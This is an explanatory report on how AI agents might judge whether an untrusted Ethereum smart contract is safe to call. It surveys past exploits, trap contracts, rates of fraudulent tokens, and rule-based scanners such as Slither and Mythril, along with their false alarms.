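# Can AI agents judge whether untrusted code is safe before they call it?

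## What an agent has to decide before it calls a contract

A smart contract is a program stored on a blockchain, a public ledger shared by many computers. It holds assets and moves them according to fixed rules when someone calls it. On Ethereum, the best-known blockchain for such programs, each contract has its own address, code, data and balance. *Introduction to smart contracts*, a page of Ethereum's developer documentation, compares a contract to a vending machine, where the right inputs guarantee a certain output without a shopkeeper. Anyone who pays the fee can put a contract on the network, and nobody has to review it first.

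AI agents now call these programs too. An agent is a language model that can use tools and take actions, such as running programs or proposing transactions. *SoK* ("systematization of knowledge", a common title for surveys in computer security), by Romandini, Mazzocca and colleagues (2025), sorts blockchain agents by what they do with a user's words. Some only answer questions about balances and prices. Others carry out instructions such as "Swap 1 ETH for USDC on Uniswap", and the most advanced pursue a goal, such as a good return, over many steps. Another *SoK*, on automated commerce, by Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026), ranks agents by how much a human supervises them. At the top two of its four levels, the agent spends from its own wallet and no person approves individual payments, so nobody else is likely to catch the error in time if the agent misjudges a stranger's code.

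### A swap on an unfamiliar exchange

Suppose an agent holds 10,000 DAI, a token meant to stay worth one US dollar. Its owner asks it to exchange 100 DAI for ether, Ethereum's own currency. The agent compares prices and finds the best one at an exchange contract it has never seen, written by someone it knows nothing about.

An agent can start by reading the code. Developers usually write contracts in a language such as Solidity and then compile them into bytecode, the long string of numbers that the blockchain executes. Bytecode is always public, but it is hard to read, and compiling discards information that nobody can fully recover. Developers therefore often publish their source as well. A verification service compiles that source again and compares the output with the bytecode at the contract's address. If the two match, the contract has verified source. Sourcify's *What is source code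 verification?* warns that a verified contract is not necessarily safe, because the service checks only that source and bytecode correspond. An agent should also be suspicious of comments, which do not affect how the program runs. *Verifying smart contracts*, in Ethereum's documentation, points out that the most common form of verification lets misleading comments and variable names through.

An agent often has no source code to read. Xiao, Killian and colleagues, in a project of the AI company Anthropic and the research programme MATS, filtered tokens that had recently appeared on Binance Smart Chain, a blockchain compatible with Ethereum. Of the about 39,000 that had traded at least once in September 2025, only 23,500 (60%) had verified source code.

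Even if an agent finds a contract's source code and it looks fine, the contract's behavior may later change. The code at an Ethereum address cannot change, but the contract there may be a proxy, which forwards calls to a second contract that holds the working logic. An administrator may be able to point the proxy at a different second contract later, so an agent that has read the current logic knows only what the code does now. Honest developers use this arrangement to fix bugs. According to *Upgrading smart contracts*, users must trust the developers not to change the logic arbitrarily, although some projects add a timelock, a forced delay that gives users time to leave.

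Next, the agent has to grant an approval, which lets another address move its tokens later. The exchange cannot take the agent's DAI without one, because a separate token contract records who owns them. Under ERC-20, Ethereum's token standard, the approved party may withdraw repeatedly, up to the approved amount in total. Applications often ask for an unlimited approval so that the user pays the approval fee only once, but that approval stays in force after the swap. MetaMask, which makes a popular wallet, advises users to set a lower limit, because someone who gave a scam application access to a tenth of their tokens is much better off than someone who gave it access to all of them.

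The agent then makes the call. Uniswap's guide *Single Swaps* shows that a call to swap tokens on Uniswap, a large exchange protocol, specifies the two tokens, the amount, the address that receives the proceeds, a deadline, and the smallest output the caller will accept. The guide's teaching example sets that minimum to zero, but the guide calls this a significant risk in real use because other traders can push the price against the caller before the swap goes through.

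Every transaction also uses gas, the unit in which Ethereum measures computation, and the sender pays for it even if the transaction fails. In an example from *Gas and fees*, a plain transfer uses 21,000 units at 12 billionths of an ether each, for a total of 0.000252 ether. If a transaction runs out of gas halfway, the network undoes its changes but keeps the fee. An agent can lose more money from a transaction that succeeds but does something it did not foresee than from the small fee on a failed swap.

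A signed transaction is final, so the agent has to judge the contract before calling it. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (Algithami, 2026) contrasts this with a request to an ordinary web service, such as a weather site. A wrong forecast does little harm, and the caller can ask again, but an error in a signed transaction can cause a permanent loss.

### What "safe to call" means

"Is this contract safe?" has no single answer, because it depends on who calls the contract, what they do, how much they put at stake and what state the blockchain is in. Once those four things are fixed, a transaction counts as safe here if the caller cannot lose more than it agreed to pay, either while the transaction runs or afterwards through permissions the transaction leaves in place. In the running example, the agent has agreed to give up 100 DAI and a gas fee, and to receive at least a stated amount of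 ether. If ether then falls in price, the trade was a poor one, but the call was still safe.

Suppose the exchange performs swaps correctly, but its administrator can also withdraw any tokens that users have approved. Some wallets let a user approve and swap in a single transaction. If the agent approves and swaps exactly 100 DAI this way, the swap uses up the approval and leaves the administrator nothing to take. If it grants an unlimited approval instead, it receives the same ether for the same 100 DAI, but the administrator can then take the other 9,900 DAI in the wallet and any that arrive later. Only the first call is safe, even though the bytecode is the same in both cases.

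Who calls the contract can matter just as much. *TrapHunter* (Wu, Liu et al., 2026) describes the Squid Game token, whose buyers lost more than $3.3 million. Its contract let the developer sell but stopped ordinary holders from selling, so a trial sale from the developer's address would have succeeded.

The chain's state includes prices, balances, administrators' settings and the contract a proxy currently points to. Any of these can change between the agent's check and execution, a problem known as state drift. This is one reason to check the transaction as well as the code.

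### Mistakes and malice

Vulnerable code contains a mistake that an attacker can use against its owner or users. Malicious code is written to harm whoever calls or runs it. Either can make the swap unsafe, because a thief may take approved tokens through a flaw in a legitimate exchange or may have built the exchange to steal them. Finding the flaw takes different skills from recognising the fraud.

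Someone who is good at finding vulnerabilities can still misjudge whether a contract is safe to call. *The Art of The Scam* (Ferreira Torres, 2019) searched more than two million Ethereum contracts and found 690 that appeared to have an exploitable hole but contained a hidden trap. These contracts had caught 240 victims and earned their creators over $90,000. They attracted people who could spot a vulnerability, or thought they could, and tried to exploit it.

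The literature often calls such programs honeypot contracts. "Trap contract" is clearer, because in network security a honeypot is a decoy that defenders set up to catch intruders. It is also broader, covering malicious contracts that look profitable or merely harmless to the caller. The trap tokens that Wu and colleagues study are the harmless-looking kind. They target ordinary investors and appear to follow the token standard.

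Bug hunters look for gaps between what the author meant the code to do and what it does, and common mistakes leave recognisable patterns. Malicious code may have no such gap. *The Deception Delta* (Schefold, 2026) distinguishes vulnerabilities, which are defects, from deceptive contracts, which are valid code that does what its author intended. Wu and colleagues similarly note that established scanners look for coding errors, so they can miss a trap that contains none.

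An agent has to judge what the caller was led to expect and whether a departure from it has an innocent reason, as many do. For example, the power to block an address from moving its tokens could help an issuer freeze stolen funds or a swindler stop buyers from selling. Wu and colleagues count this ambiguity among the main obstacles to detection. Some researchers now treat intent as a separate classification problem. *Detecting Malicious Intents in Smart Contracts with Pre-trained Programming Language Models* (2025) presents a model that recognises ten categories of harmful intent, though it cannot yet identify the lines of code responsible.

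The author's motive matters a great deal in practice because a reader with limited time has to choose where to look. Unlike an honest programmer, who doesn't choose where mistakes fall, a thief can put the harm wherever a reviewer seems least likely to search. Motive would be irrelevant to a reader who could work out every possible effect of the code, since a safe call is defined only in terms of losses.

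### Counting right and wrong verdicts

Four rates describe how well a check performs. To define them, suppose an agent runs the same check on 1,000 contracts, of which 50 are unsafe for the call it plans to make.

| | Check flags it | Check clears it | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Unsafe | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Safe | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of contracts the agent meets that are unsafe, here 50 of 1,000, or 5%. Recall is the share of unsafe contracts that the check flags, 45 of 50, or 90%. The false-positive rate is the share of safe contracts that it flags, 95 of 950, or 10%. Precision is the share of flagged contracts that are unsafe, 45 of 140, or 32%, so about two in three warnings are false alarms.

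For an agent about to spend money, the cleared contracts matter most. Five of those 860 are unsafe, or 0.6%. If half of the 1,000 contracts were unsafe, the same check would flag 450 of the 500 unsafe ones and clear the other 50, along with 450 safe ones. Precision would rise to 90%, but one in ten cleared contracts would be unsafe.

TrapHunter, the detection tool that Wu and colleagues built, averaged 81.8% precision and 85.4% recall across three language models on 269 real contracts. At that recall, it missed about one trap in seven. Its precision depends on the mix of cases in the test, which came from known exploits and registries of backdoored contracts, and would be lower where traps are rarer.

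Nobody seems to know how rare malicious contracts are. Wu and colleagues report that in July 2025 Etherscan, a site for browsing Ethereum's records, listed 1,646,089 token contracts and gave only 2,147 of them an "OK" or "Neutral" reputation. They take this as a sign of how many tokens are suspicious or unverified. It is weak evidence for a base rate, since a token may lack a good reputation only because nobody has looked at it. The rate may also be different among the contracts an agent encounters, because the agent finds them through searches, and some may turn up there because their creators wanted them to be found.

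### Why contracts are a good place to test this

An agent faces the same decision when it installs a software package or runs a script from the internet, but contracts are easier to study. Xiao and colleagues chose them because their logic is public, they run with no human in the loop, and researchers can price a theft in dollars by carrying it out on a simulated blockchain. Execution is also deterministic, so the same call from the same starting state gives the same result. A researcher can copy the chain's state at a chosen moment, make the call, and see whether the money left. Each contract is also small, because Ethereum caps its size at 24 kilobytes, although it can call others and so form part of a much larger system.

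Reports and working code from well-known thefts are public, so a model may have read them in training. A test on those cases may then partly measure memory, a problem researchers call contamination. To limit it, Xiao and colleagues also reported results separately for contracts that attackers exploited after the models' training data ended.

They argue that attacking contracts takes much the same skills as attacking other software, such as following a program's flow and checking its boundary cases. That seems plausible for finding mistakes. The skill of recognising malice may not carry over as well, because a trap depends on what its victims expect, and people expect different things from an exchange than from a software package.

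A harder problem with any score, on contracts or elsewhere, is that recall on last year's traps predicts recall on next year's only if the two are alike, and the people who write traps have every reason to make them different. An author with access to the same scanners and language models can test a contract against them before publishing it. In the worst case, every trap the agent meets has already passed the check, and 90% recall on older examples offers no protection. A high score on honest mistakes or old frauds therefore doesn't show whether anyone can rely on a judgement of "safe" when the author of the code wants it to be wrong.

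## What past exploits show a check must catch

Public catalogues describe hundreds of thefts from smart contracts and are a natural starting point for designing an AI agent's check, but they contain very little code that stole from its callers. The people who compile them mostly want to help developers protect contracts, so they mainly record attacks on honest code.

### Four catalogues and what they leave out

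DeFiHackLabs' *DeFi Hacks Reproduce* lets a reader rerun past attacks on a copy of the blockchain as it stood just before each theft. (DeFi is decentralised finance, in which contracts do the work of banks and exchanges.) It held 572 incidents in early 2025 and 687 by mid-2026, according to the software blog Starlog. Because each entry runs, it is good evidence of how the theft worked. The format favours thefts that call a contract in a way its author did not expect, since a theft made with a stolen private key and an ordinary transfer leaves little to reproduce. Researchers also use the collection to test AI agents, and Xiao and colleagues drew on it for the 405 exploited contracts in their benchmark.

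The SWC Registry, short for Smart Contract Weakness Classification, lists types of weakness rather than incidents. Consensys Diligence's *All smart contract security issues in one place* (2019) likens it to the Common Weakness Enumeration, a much older list for ordinary software. *EIP-1470*, the Ethereum Improvement Proposal behind the registry, defines a test case as a sample contract, its compiled form and a record of the weaknesses in it. These test cases are useful for testing scanners, but the registry does not record how often each weakness led to a theft or how much it cost. Its maintainers have added nothing since 2020 and warn that it has gaps. It has no entry for rounding errors or price manipulation, which enabled some of the largest recent thefts.

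A more current list comes from OWASP (2026), a non-profit best known for ranking web application flaws. Its Smart Contract Top 10 puts access control first, followed by faulty business logic and manipulated prices. Reentrancy and integer overflow, two long-known faults, come eighth and ninth. OWASP based the ranking on a survey of practitioners and incidents from 2025, and presents it as a forecast for 2026. According to the audit firm Zealynx, in *OWASP Smart Contract Top 10*, the data cover 122 incidents and about $905 million in losses. CyberNewswire (2026) reports that OWASP puts attacks on governance, shared wallets and infrastructure in another list.

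The ten categories overlap, so their order is only a rough guide to where to look. For example, one category covers flash loans, which need no collateral because the borrower repays within the same transaction. A flash loan gives an attacker the capital to exploit some other flaw, so the same theft could fit either category.

*A curated database of blockchain attack incidents with losses over $100K*, kept by the security company BlockSec, contains attacks that the company's own monitoring product detected. BlockSec delays publication to prevent misuse. The statistics in its *Overview of the Web3 Security Landscape in 2023* (2024) exclude poor key management and rug pulls, which are frauds in which a project's promoters run off with the investors' money. They therefore omit the theft from Mixin Network, the largest of 2023.

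These catalogues also draw on one another. OWASP uses both BlockSec and DeFiHackLabs, and BlockSec links to DeFiHackLabs' reproductions. If all three emphasize the same cause, that is closer to one piece of evidence than to three.

### What a reader of the code could have seen

The six cases below are in rough order of how much a reader would have needed beyond the contract's source.

| Case | Loss | Cause | Where the fault was visible |
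|---|---:|---|---|
| The DAO, June 2016 | 3.6 million ether, then over $50 million | Reentrancy | In the contract's source |
| Balancer, November 2025 | Over $125 million, including copies of its code | Rounding | In the source, but its consequences were not |
| Parity wallet, July 2017 | About 153,000 ether, then $30 million | Missing access control | In the wallet and a shared library, read together |
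| Cork, May 2025 | About $12 million | Price manipulation and missing access control | Partly in the code, partly in how its modules and the market interacted |
| Truebit, January 2026 | About $26 million | Integer overflow | In the bytecode, because the source was unpublished |
| Bybit, February 2025 | About $1.5 billion | Tampering with a signing page | Only in operations |

The DAO was an investment fund run by a contract on Ethereum. When an investor withdrew money, the contract sent the ether before reducing the investor's recorded balance. Sending ether to another contract can trigger that contract's code, so the recipient could request more before The DAO updated its records. Programmers call this flaw reentrancy. Anyone who knew about it could find it by checking the order of a few steps. Programmers were discussing it in public, and five days before the theft, Slock.it, the company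 behind the code, assured investors that a bug of this type put no funds at risk.

Balancer's auditors were more careful but still could not tell how serious the fault in its code was. Balancer runs pools of tokens that depositors supply and other people trade against. Contracts calculate in whole numbers, so they must round, and some of Balancer's calculations rounded in the wrong direction. The error in an ordinary trade was too small to matter. But according to BlockSec's *Top 10 "Awesome" Security Incidents in 2025* (2026), an attacker combined trades so that the rounding errors distorted the price of a pool share, then withdrew assets at a profit.

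The audit firm Trail of Bits had reported the underlying rounding problem in an October 2021 review of an earlier type of pool. It could not determine whether the rounding was exploitable there, so it marked the finding "undetermined severity". In September 2022, the firm reviewed the type of pool that was later robbed, but the mathematical library containing the fault was outside the review's scope. Trail of Bits' *Balancer hack analysis and guidance for the DeFi ecosystem* (2025) says the error can become profitable to exploit in special conditions, such as when a pool holds little money and has particular settings.

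Seeing a flaw in the code does not always reveal how much damage it can do. Balancer's auditors saw the faulty rounding step but did not realize that attackers could use it to steal more than $100 million. An agent that ignored such steps would have approved Balancer, but refusing every contract with a doubtful rounding step would mean rejecting many that are harmless in practice. Arithmetic errors also enabled other recent thefts. BlockSec traces the $223 million loss at Cetus, an exchange on the Sui blockchain, to one incorrect threshold in a helper function. Bunni, another exchange, lost $8.4 million to a rounding error after passing several audits.

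A reader would have needed to look at more than one contract to find the flaw in Parity's wallets, which were designed to require several owners to agree to a payment. Each wallet contained little code and passed most calls to a shared library. The library's set-up function, which recorded the owners, did not check whether the wallet already had owners, and anyone could call it through the wallet. A thief used it to take ownership. The code for both was public, but someone who read only the wallet would have seen little more than an instruction to forward calls.

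Parity then deployed a new library, but nobody ran the set-up function on the library itself. In November 2017 a stranger claimed ownership of it and destroyed it, freezing about 514,000 ether in the wallets that depended on it. A reader could have foreseen this only by checking the library's current state on the blockchain as well as its code.

The exploit of Cork, which sold protection against a token losing its expected value, combined two faults that BlockSec judges were not catastrophic on their own. Cork priced new protection using a measure of recent trading that rose steeply as expiry approached, so late trades could greatly distort it. Also, a function that should have accepted calls from only one trusted contract didn't check who was calling. A reader could have found the missing check by looking at that one function. Finding the pricing fault required working out what a trader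 might do just before expiry and how that would affect a different market.

A well-known fault can also reappear between contracts. GMX, a trading platform, lost about $42 million to reentrancy in July 2025, nine years after The DAO was exploited through the same fault. GMX's order-handling contract had a reentrancy guard, but BlockSec explains that the guard did not stop calls into a second contract, the vault. A check that only looked for a guard would have missed the fault. GMX had been running for years, so a long record without a theft would have been misleading too.

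### When the source is missing

The SWC Registry had listed Truebit's type of bug long before the theft. Computers store numbers in fields of fixed size, and a result too large for its field can overflow, wrapping round to a small number much as a car's odometer returns to zero. BlockSec's *1月におけるDeFiインシデントトップ3* (2026), a Japanese-language round-up of that January's largest incidents, explains that Truebit's contract used an old version of Solidity that did not check for overflow by default. The overflow was in the function that set the price of Truebit's token, so an attacker could buy large amounts for almost nothing and sell them back to the contract, which lost 8,535 ether. With published source code, this would have been one of the easier bugs to catch for a reader who knew what to look for.

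Some developers withhold their source code, hoping this makes their contracts harder for attackers to study. In June 2026, the cryptocurrency-tracing company Chainalysis identified five protocols whose exploited contracts had no verified source code at the time. Crowdfund Insider's *AI Is Accelerating Discovery of DeFi and Smart Contract Attack Vectors* describes how attackers turn bytecode back into more readable code and then use language models to search it for flaws. These five cases don't show whether contracts without verified source code are exploited more often than contracts with it, because nobody has compared them with a matching group of verified contracts.

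*Insecurity Through Obscurity* (Yang, 2025) provides more systematic evidence that closed code contains exploitable flaws. It reports working exploits for 394 closed-source contracts, with potential losses of $10.6 million, and 104 real attacks on trading bots, which lost a total of $2.76 million. Missing source code probably hampers a cautious caller more than a thief, who needs to find only one flaw and can work on a promising contract for weeks. The caller wants to know that nothing in the contract is harmful, and usually wants to know soon.

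### Stolen keys and signing systems

Reading Bybit's wallet contract would not have prevented the exchange's loss. Attackers compromised the computer of a developer at Safe, which supplied Bybit's wallet software, then altered the web page where Bybit's staff approved transactions. According to BlockSec, the altered transaction switched the wallet to malicious code, which let the attackers empty it. The contract accepted the change because the required signers had signed the transaction.

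Thieves took even more from Binance on October 29, 2026, again using valid signatures. Chainalysis' *The $6.4 Billion Binance Exploit* (2026) found that the attacker submitted signed authorisations that let one of the exchange's wallets run the attacker's code. Other wallets appeared to send money through ordinary signed transfers. The code on the blockchain cannot show how the attacker obtained such signatures, because that depends on Binance's systems.

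Sometimes the code does contain a hint of the risk. Halborn's *The Biggest DeFi Hacks of 2025* reports that UPCX, a payment platform, lost about $70 million through a malicious update to its contract, and attributes the loss to a compromised private key. Someone reading the code beforehand could not have known that the key would be stolen, but could have seen that whoever held it could replace the code, and asked what would happen if the holder were dishonest or careless.

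The fault can also lie in the network that runs a contract. In September 2026, hackers withdrew $320 million in bitcoin from Liquid Network, a system built alongside Bitcoin. Chainalysis' *How The $320M Exploit of Liquid Network Went Down* (2026) traces the theft to a flaw in the software that validated the network's transactions, which let the hackers create tokens with no bitcoin behind them. An agent that reads a contract normally assumes the network will execute it correctly.

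Failures outside contract code cause a minority of incidents but most of the losses. Chainalysis estimated total thefts in 2025 at more than $3.4 billion, according to DeepStrike's *Web3 Security Statistics*. The contract failures in OWASP's data cost roughly a quarter of that, although the two organisations count differently. Hacken's *Q2 2026 Security & Compliance Report* (2026) recorded 67 incidents and $764 million in losses for the quarter. Contract exploits made up 44 of the incidents, but compromised keys and signing systems accounted for 88.3% of the losses. The contract exploits therefore cost at most about $89 million in total, or an average of about $2 million each.

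Other counts give contracts a larger share. Beosin's *2026 H1 Global Web3 Security Report* attributes $713 million in losses in the first half of the year to 94 incidents involving vulnerable contracts, and $630 million to social engineering, in which criminals trick people into giving them money or access. The longer period explains some of the difference from Hacken's figures, but classification may also matter. For example, KelpDAO lost about $290 million in April. BlockSec blames an insecure configuration that attackers exploited by compromising outside infrastructure, so a report could reasonably count the loss under either contracts or operations.

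*Crypto Hack Losses Triple in 2026* (Francis, 2026) puts losses for the year to early November at $8.74 billion, compared with $2.51 billion for 2025. The Binance theft makes up nearly three quarters of the 2026 total. A small number of incidents also caused most of November's losses. CertiK, another security company, counted $268.2 million in losses that month, of which 11 wallet breaches accounted for $207.6 million, according to *11 Crypto Wallet Breaches Cost $208 Million in November* (Rivas, 2026).

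These totals mostly measure what exchanges and large protocols lost. An agent with a few thousand dollars faces different dangers, so its designer shouldn't infer from the totals that code hardly matters.

### Code written to rob the caller

None of the cases above began with a contract built as a trap. Such contracts seldom reach the catalogues, partly because each one tends to take little money. The trap contracts that Ferreira Torres and colleagues found in 2019 took some $375 per victim and about $90,000 in total, which is less than the $100,000 that BlockSec requires for a single entry.

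Ferreira Torres and colleagues sorted known examples of these traps into eight techniques, then built a tool, HoneyBadger, to find them. It treats a contract's inputs as unknowns and works out where each possible path through the code leads. When they checked its reports by hand, 87% were real traps. Some of the traps relied on surprising compiler behaviour, and others on information that a popular website for viewing contracts did not display. In the second group, a victim could read the source correctly and still be wrong about the contract's state.

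They found that roughly one in 3,000 of the contracts they searched was a trap. The true share of malicious contracts was probably higher, because the tool looked only for contracts that appear exploitable, and only for techniques its makers already knew.

Fraudulent tokens are far more common, at least on open exchanges. In *Trade or Trick?* (2021), Xia and colleagues collected Uniswap V2 transactions, looked for tokens linked to known scams, and used machine learning to find more. They identified over 10,000 scam tokens, about half of all those listed. The scammers had made at least $16 million from 39,762 potential victims. The estimated share of scam tokens is several years old and relies partly on a classifier, but errors seem unlikely to bring it anywhere near one in 3,000.

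An agent would need to behave very differently under the two rates. If one contract in 3,000 is a trap, the check from the earlier worked example raises about 330 false alarms for every trap it catches. If half are traps, the main worry is that one in ten of the contracts it clears is unsafe. An agent that trades newly listed tokens should assume a rate much closer to the second.

Not all scam tokens have malicious code. Xia and colleagues found tricks and backdoors in only some of the scam tokens they studied. In a typical rug pull, the creator puts a new token and some ether into a trading pool, waits for buyers to add more ether, and then withdraws the ether. The token may be an ordinary program. The warning signs are that the creator controls the pool and that the token has no history.

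*Token Spammers, Rug Pulls, and Sniper Bots* (Cernera et al., 2023) found that about 60% of tokens on Ethereum and Binance Smart Chain were active for less than a day, and that 1% of addresses had created between 20% and 25% of all the tokens. Many of these were disposable tokens used for one-day rug pulls, which made an estimated $240 million. A check that looked up the creator's earlier tokens could have caught some of them without reading any code.

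If a token is built so that buyers cannot sell it, a thorough enough reader can find the restriction, or at least find that someone has the power to impose it. The program has to enforce the restriction, so it must appear in the token's code, in another contract that the token calls, or in a setting that one of them reads. The Squid Game token had such a restriction, but finding it was easier than recognising that it would stop ordinary buyers from selling.

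More recent totals suggest that attacks on individuals have grown. Beosin attributes $337 million in losses in the first half of 2026 to attacks on individual users and another $303 million to exploits of miscellaneous tokens and unidentified contracts. GoPlus, a security company with a broader catalogue, recorded over 1,200 incidents in 2025, about ten times as many as OWASP. MEXC's *Web3 Security in 2025* reports that GoPlus names phishing and fraudulent tokens among the main causes. These totals do not give a base rate, because they leave out the contracts that did no harm.

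A malicious contract can also complete a swap as promised and later use a leftover approval to take the user's tokens, and a serious flaw in a legitimate contract can expose users to the same loss. On January 25, 2026, attackers took about $17 million through SwapNet and Aperture Finance. BlockSec's January round-up reports that users of the trading service Matcha Meta lost over $13 million of that. The two contracts failed to restrict the calls they would pass on, so an attacker could make them spend tokens that users had approved. The victims had already finished using the contracts but were exposed because they had left their approvals in place. Neither contract had published source code.

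### How the danger depends on the call

Someone who had deposited money in an affected Balancer pool could have lost most of it in the theft, while someone who swapped an exact amount of tokens the day before and left no approval in place lost nothing to the attacker, even though the flaw was already there. Most of the catalogued exploits likewise threatened deposits more than single swaps, so they mainly show the risk of leaving money in a contract. A depositor needs the code to withstand everyone who may study it for as long as the money stays there. A check for deposits should therefore cover faulty arithmetic, missing access controls and the way the contract depends on other contracts.

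For a single swap, most of these exploits matter less than whether the contract will deliver the promised tokens. An agent buying an unfamiliar token also needs to know whether it can resell the token, who could block the sale, and who could withdraw the liquidity needed for it. The token's code may show whether resale is possible, but the other two answers also depend on current settings and ownership. If the agent approves a contract to spend its tokens, it has to consider anything that could trigger that spending, including a bug the contract's author never noticed.

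The division isn't perfect, because a dishonest author can leave a familiar mistake in a contract and exploit it later. Knowledge of past accidents would help an agent catch the mistake.

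## Fetching the code and scanning it with rule-based tools

Before an agent can judge an untrusted contract, it has to find the code that will run, which is often not at the address the agent plans to call.

### Finding the code

An agent reaches a blockchain through a node, a computer that keeps a copy of the ledger and answers queries about it. Romandini and colleagues describe the software between the agent and the blockchain, which includes node connections, indexes of past data and a description of each contract's functions and inputs. In the running example, the agent first requests the bytecode at the exchange's address. It must query the right blockchain, since the same address can hold different programs on different chains. If the node returns nothing, the address holds no program, and a payment to it would only transfer the money.

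The agent then looks for verified source code, and often there is none. Durieux, Abreu and colleagues (2019), in *Empirical Review of Automated Analysis Tools on 47,587 Ethereum Smart Contracts*, found source code on Etherscan for 972,975 of 2,263,096 contract addresses with at least one transaction, or 43%. Abdelaziz, Alsaghir and Ali (2026), in *Where Do Smart Contract Security Analyzers Fall Short?*, retrieved verified source for 309 of the 756 addresses they tried from an older research dataset. Durieux and colleagues also found that 95% of the source files they retrieved were duplicates, so an agent can often recognise code that other people have already studied. But a copy may have a different owner and different settings from the original, so a match identifies only the program.

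Next, the agent checks whether the contract is a proxy. A proxy's code is usually short and relies on an instruction called DELEGATECALL, which runs another contract's code on the proxy's own storage. Many proxies follow the ERC-1967 standard, which fixes where in storage they keep the logic contract's address, so the agent can read the current address from a node. Other designs write the address into the bytecode, where nobody can change it, or look it up in a third contract on every call. Some send different functions to different logic contracts. The agent follows these addresses until it reaches the code that carries out the call, and looks for verified source at each contract. Reading only the proxy would reveal little, as with a Parity wallet. Balances and settings stay in the proxy's storage, so the agent has to read the code at the logic contract's address and the values at the proxy's.

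Finding out who can replace the logic can take just as long. ERC-1967 also reserves a place for an administrator's address, but in some designs the logic contract contains the upgrade function and determines who may use it. The administrator's address may belong to one person's key, a wallet that needs several signatures, a timelock or a voting contract. In the last two cases, the agent has to look up who controls that contract.

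The agent also needs a list of the other contracts that the code calls. For a swap, these include both token contracts and perhaps an oracle, a contract that supplies prices. Some of their addresses are in the code and others are in storage, where the agent can read the current values. If a function takes an address from its caller or computes one as it runs, the agent can't make a complete list in advance.

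### When only bytecode exists

Without verified source, the agent has to work from bytecode. A decompiler splits the bytecode into instructions, traces the jumps between them to rebuild branches and loops, and guesses where functions begin and what the variables are. Comments and variable names can't be recovered. Function names are missing too, but the bytecode normally contains a four-byte identifier for each public function, which the compiler computes from the function's name and input types. Public databases match many of these identifiers to known names. A match is only a hint about what the function does, because two names can share an identifier and the author can give a function any name.

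Bytecode does make calls to other contracts easier to find. Solidity has two ways to write such a call, and they look quite different in source code. Ressi, Spanò and colleagues (2026), in *Reentrancy Detection in the Age of LLMs*, point out that both compile to the same instruction, so a tool that reads bytecode has only one form to look for.

Some bytecode tools have worked badly in practice. Vandal, which decompiles bytecode and then searches the result for patterns, failed on 69% of the 432 contracts that Ressi and colleagues collected. DLVA, a machine-learning tool that reads bytecode, missed 97.9% of the contracts with reentrancy flaws in Abdelaziz and colleagues' test. Many analysis tools are also unmaintained, according to a review of 140 of them cited in *Evolution of Automated Weakness Detection in Ethereum Bytecode* (2023).

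Abdelaziz and colleagues found that Slither was the most popular scanner among the developers and auditors they surveyed. Slither needs source code, so an agent could not have used it on the 40% of traded tokens in Xiao and colleagues' sample that had no verified source.

### How the scanners work

*Slither* (Feist, Grieco and Groce, 2019) describes a tool of the same name that examines a contract without running it. The Solidity compiler first turns the source code into a tree of expressions. Slither uses this tree to work out which contracts inherit code from others and in what order statements can run. It then translates the program into a simpler language with fewer than 40 instructions. In one form of this language, every assignment creates a new version of a variable. If a program sets a fee to 3 and later doubles it, the translation has fee₁ = 3 and fee₂ = 2 × fee₁, which makes it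 easy to trace where a value came from. Slither then computes which functions read and write each stored variable and which values a user can influence. Finally, its detectors search these results for patterns of known faults. Slither had just over twenty public detectors in 2019 and now has more than 70 checks.

To reduce false alarms, Slither treats a function as protected if the function directly compares the caller's address with something, as owner-only functions usually do. This shortcut makes sense for developers checking their own contracts, but owner-only functions may be the most dangerous ones for an agent calling a stranger's contract, because the owner may be trying to steal from it.

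Mythril reads bytecode and uses symbolic execution, which follows the program with unknowns in place of inputs. A request to withdraw 5 ether becomes a request to withdraw an amount *a*. When the program tests whether *a* exceeds the caller's balance *b*, Mythril can follow both branches, recording *a* > *b* for one and *a* ≤ *b* for the other. If a path leads to something suspicious, a program called a solver searches for values that satisfy every condition along the way. Any values it finds show how to trigger the fault. If none exist, the path is impossible and Mythril can ignore it.

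A contract can have too many paths for Mythril to check them all. Twenty independent yes-or-no tests give 2²⁰ paths, about a million, and some faults appear only after several transactions in a row. Mythril has to limit its search, so finding no faults is far from proving that no execution has one. Abdelaziz and colleagues allowed 15 minutes per contract, and Mythril took 8 to 12 minutes on average, depending on the type of fault.

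A fuzzer runs the contract many times on generated inputs and sequences of calls. Many fuzzers keep the inputs that reach new parts of the code and vary them further. Random variation rarely gets past a condition that only one number in billions satisfies, but a solver can often compute that number from the condition. ConFuzzius therefore combines fuzzing with a little symbolic execution.

Fuzzers also need a definition of failure. Ressi and colleagues explain that sFuzz reports reentrancy only if an attacking contract it generated re-enters the target. Echidna instead relies on its user to state a property that should always hold, such as that a contract never owes its depositors more than it has. A developer can write such properties fairly easily, but a caller first has to work out what the stranger's contract is supposed to do.

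### A true alarm and a false one

Feist and colleagues illustrate reentrancy, the flaw that emptied The DAO, with a withdrawal function that does three things:

1. Look up the caller's recorded balance.
2. Send the caller that much ether, and cancel everything if the payment fails.
3. Set the recorded balance to zero.

Slither's reentrancy rule is simple enough to apply by hand. In *Ignore reentrancy in executeBatch and update Slither config*, 0xalpharush explains that Slither collects the variables a function reads before an external call and the variables it writes afterwards. If a variable is in both groups and an outsider can call back into the contract, Slither reports it. *ETH reentrancy through uncapped calls* documents much the same rule for Foundry, a popular developers' toolkit, but limits it to payments without a fixed cap on the recipient's gas. The rule excludes two of Solidity's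 payment commands because they pass on only 2,300 units of gas, too little for the recipient to call back.

The function above reads the balance in step 1, pays in step 2 and writes the balance in step 3. The balance is in both groups, so the rule correctly raises an alarm. If a caller with 1 ether on record calls back during step 2, the record still shows 1 ether and the contract pays again.

A small change to the function can make the alarm false. If step 3 subtracted the payment from the record instead of setting it to zero, the second subtraction would take the record below zero. Solidity has cancelled such transactions by default since version 0.8, so the thief would get nothing. The function would still match the rule.

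c-kado (2024), in *Slither detects reentrancy vulnerability against the code using a mutex*, reported a false alarm on a function with a lock:

1. Stop if the lock is on.
2. Turn the lock on.
3. Check the caller's recorded balance and subtract the amount.
4. Send the ether, and cancel everything if the payment fails.
5. Turn the lock off.

This function updates the balance before it pays, and a second call would stop at step 1 anyway. But it still matches the rule, because the lock is a stored variable that the function reads in step 1 and writes in step 5, after the payment. When c-kado moved the same lock into a modifier, a reusable wrapper that Solidity puts around a function, Slither no longer flagged the function, although both versions do the same thing.

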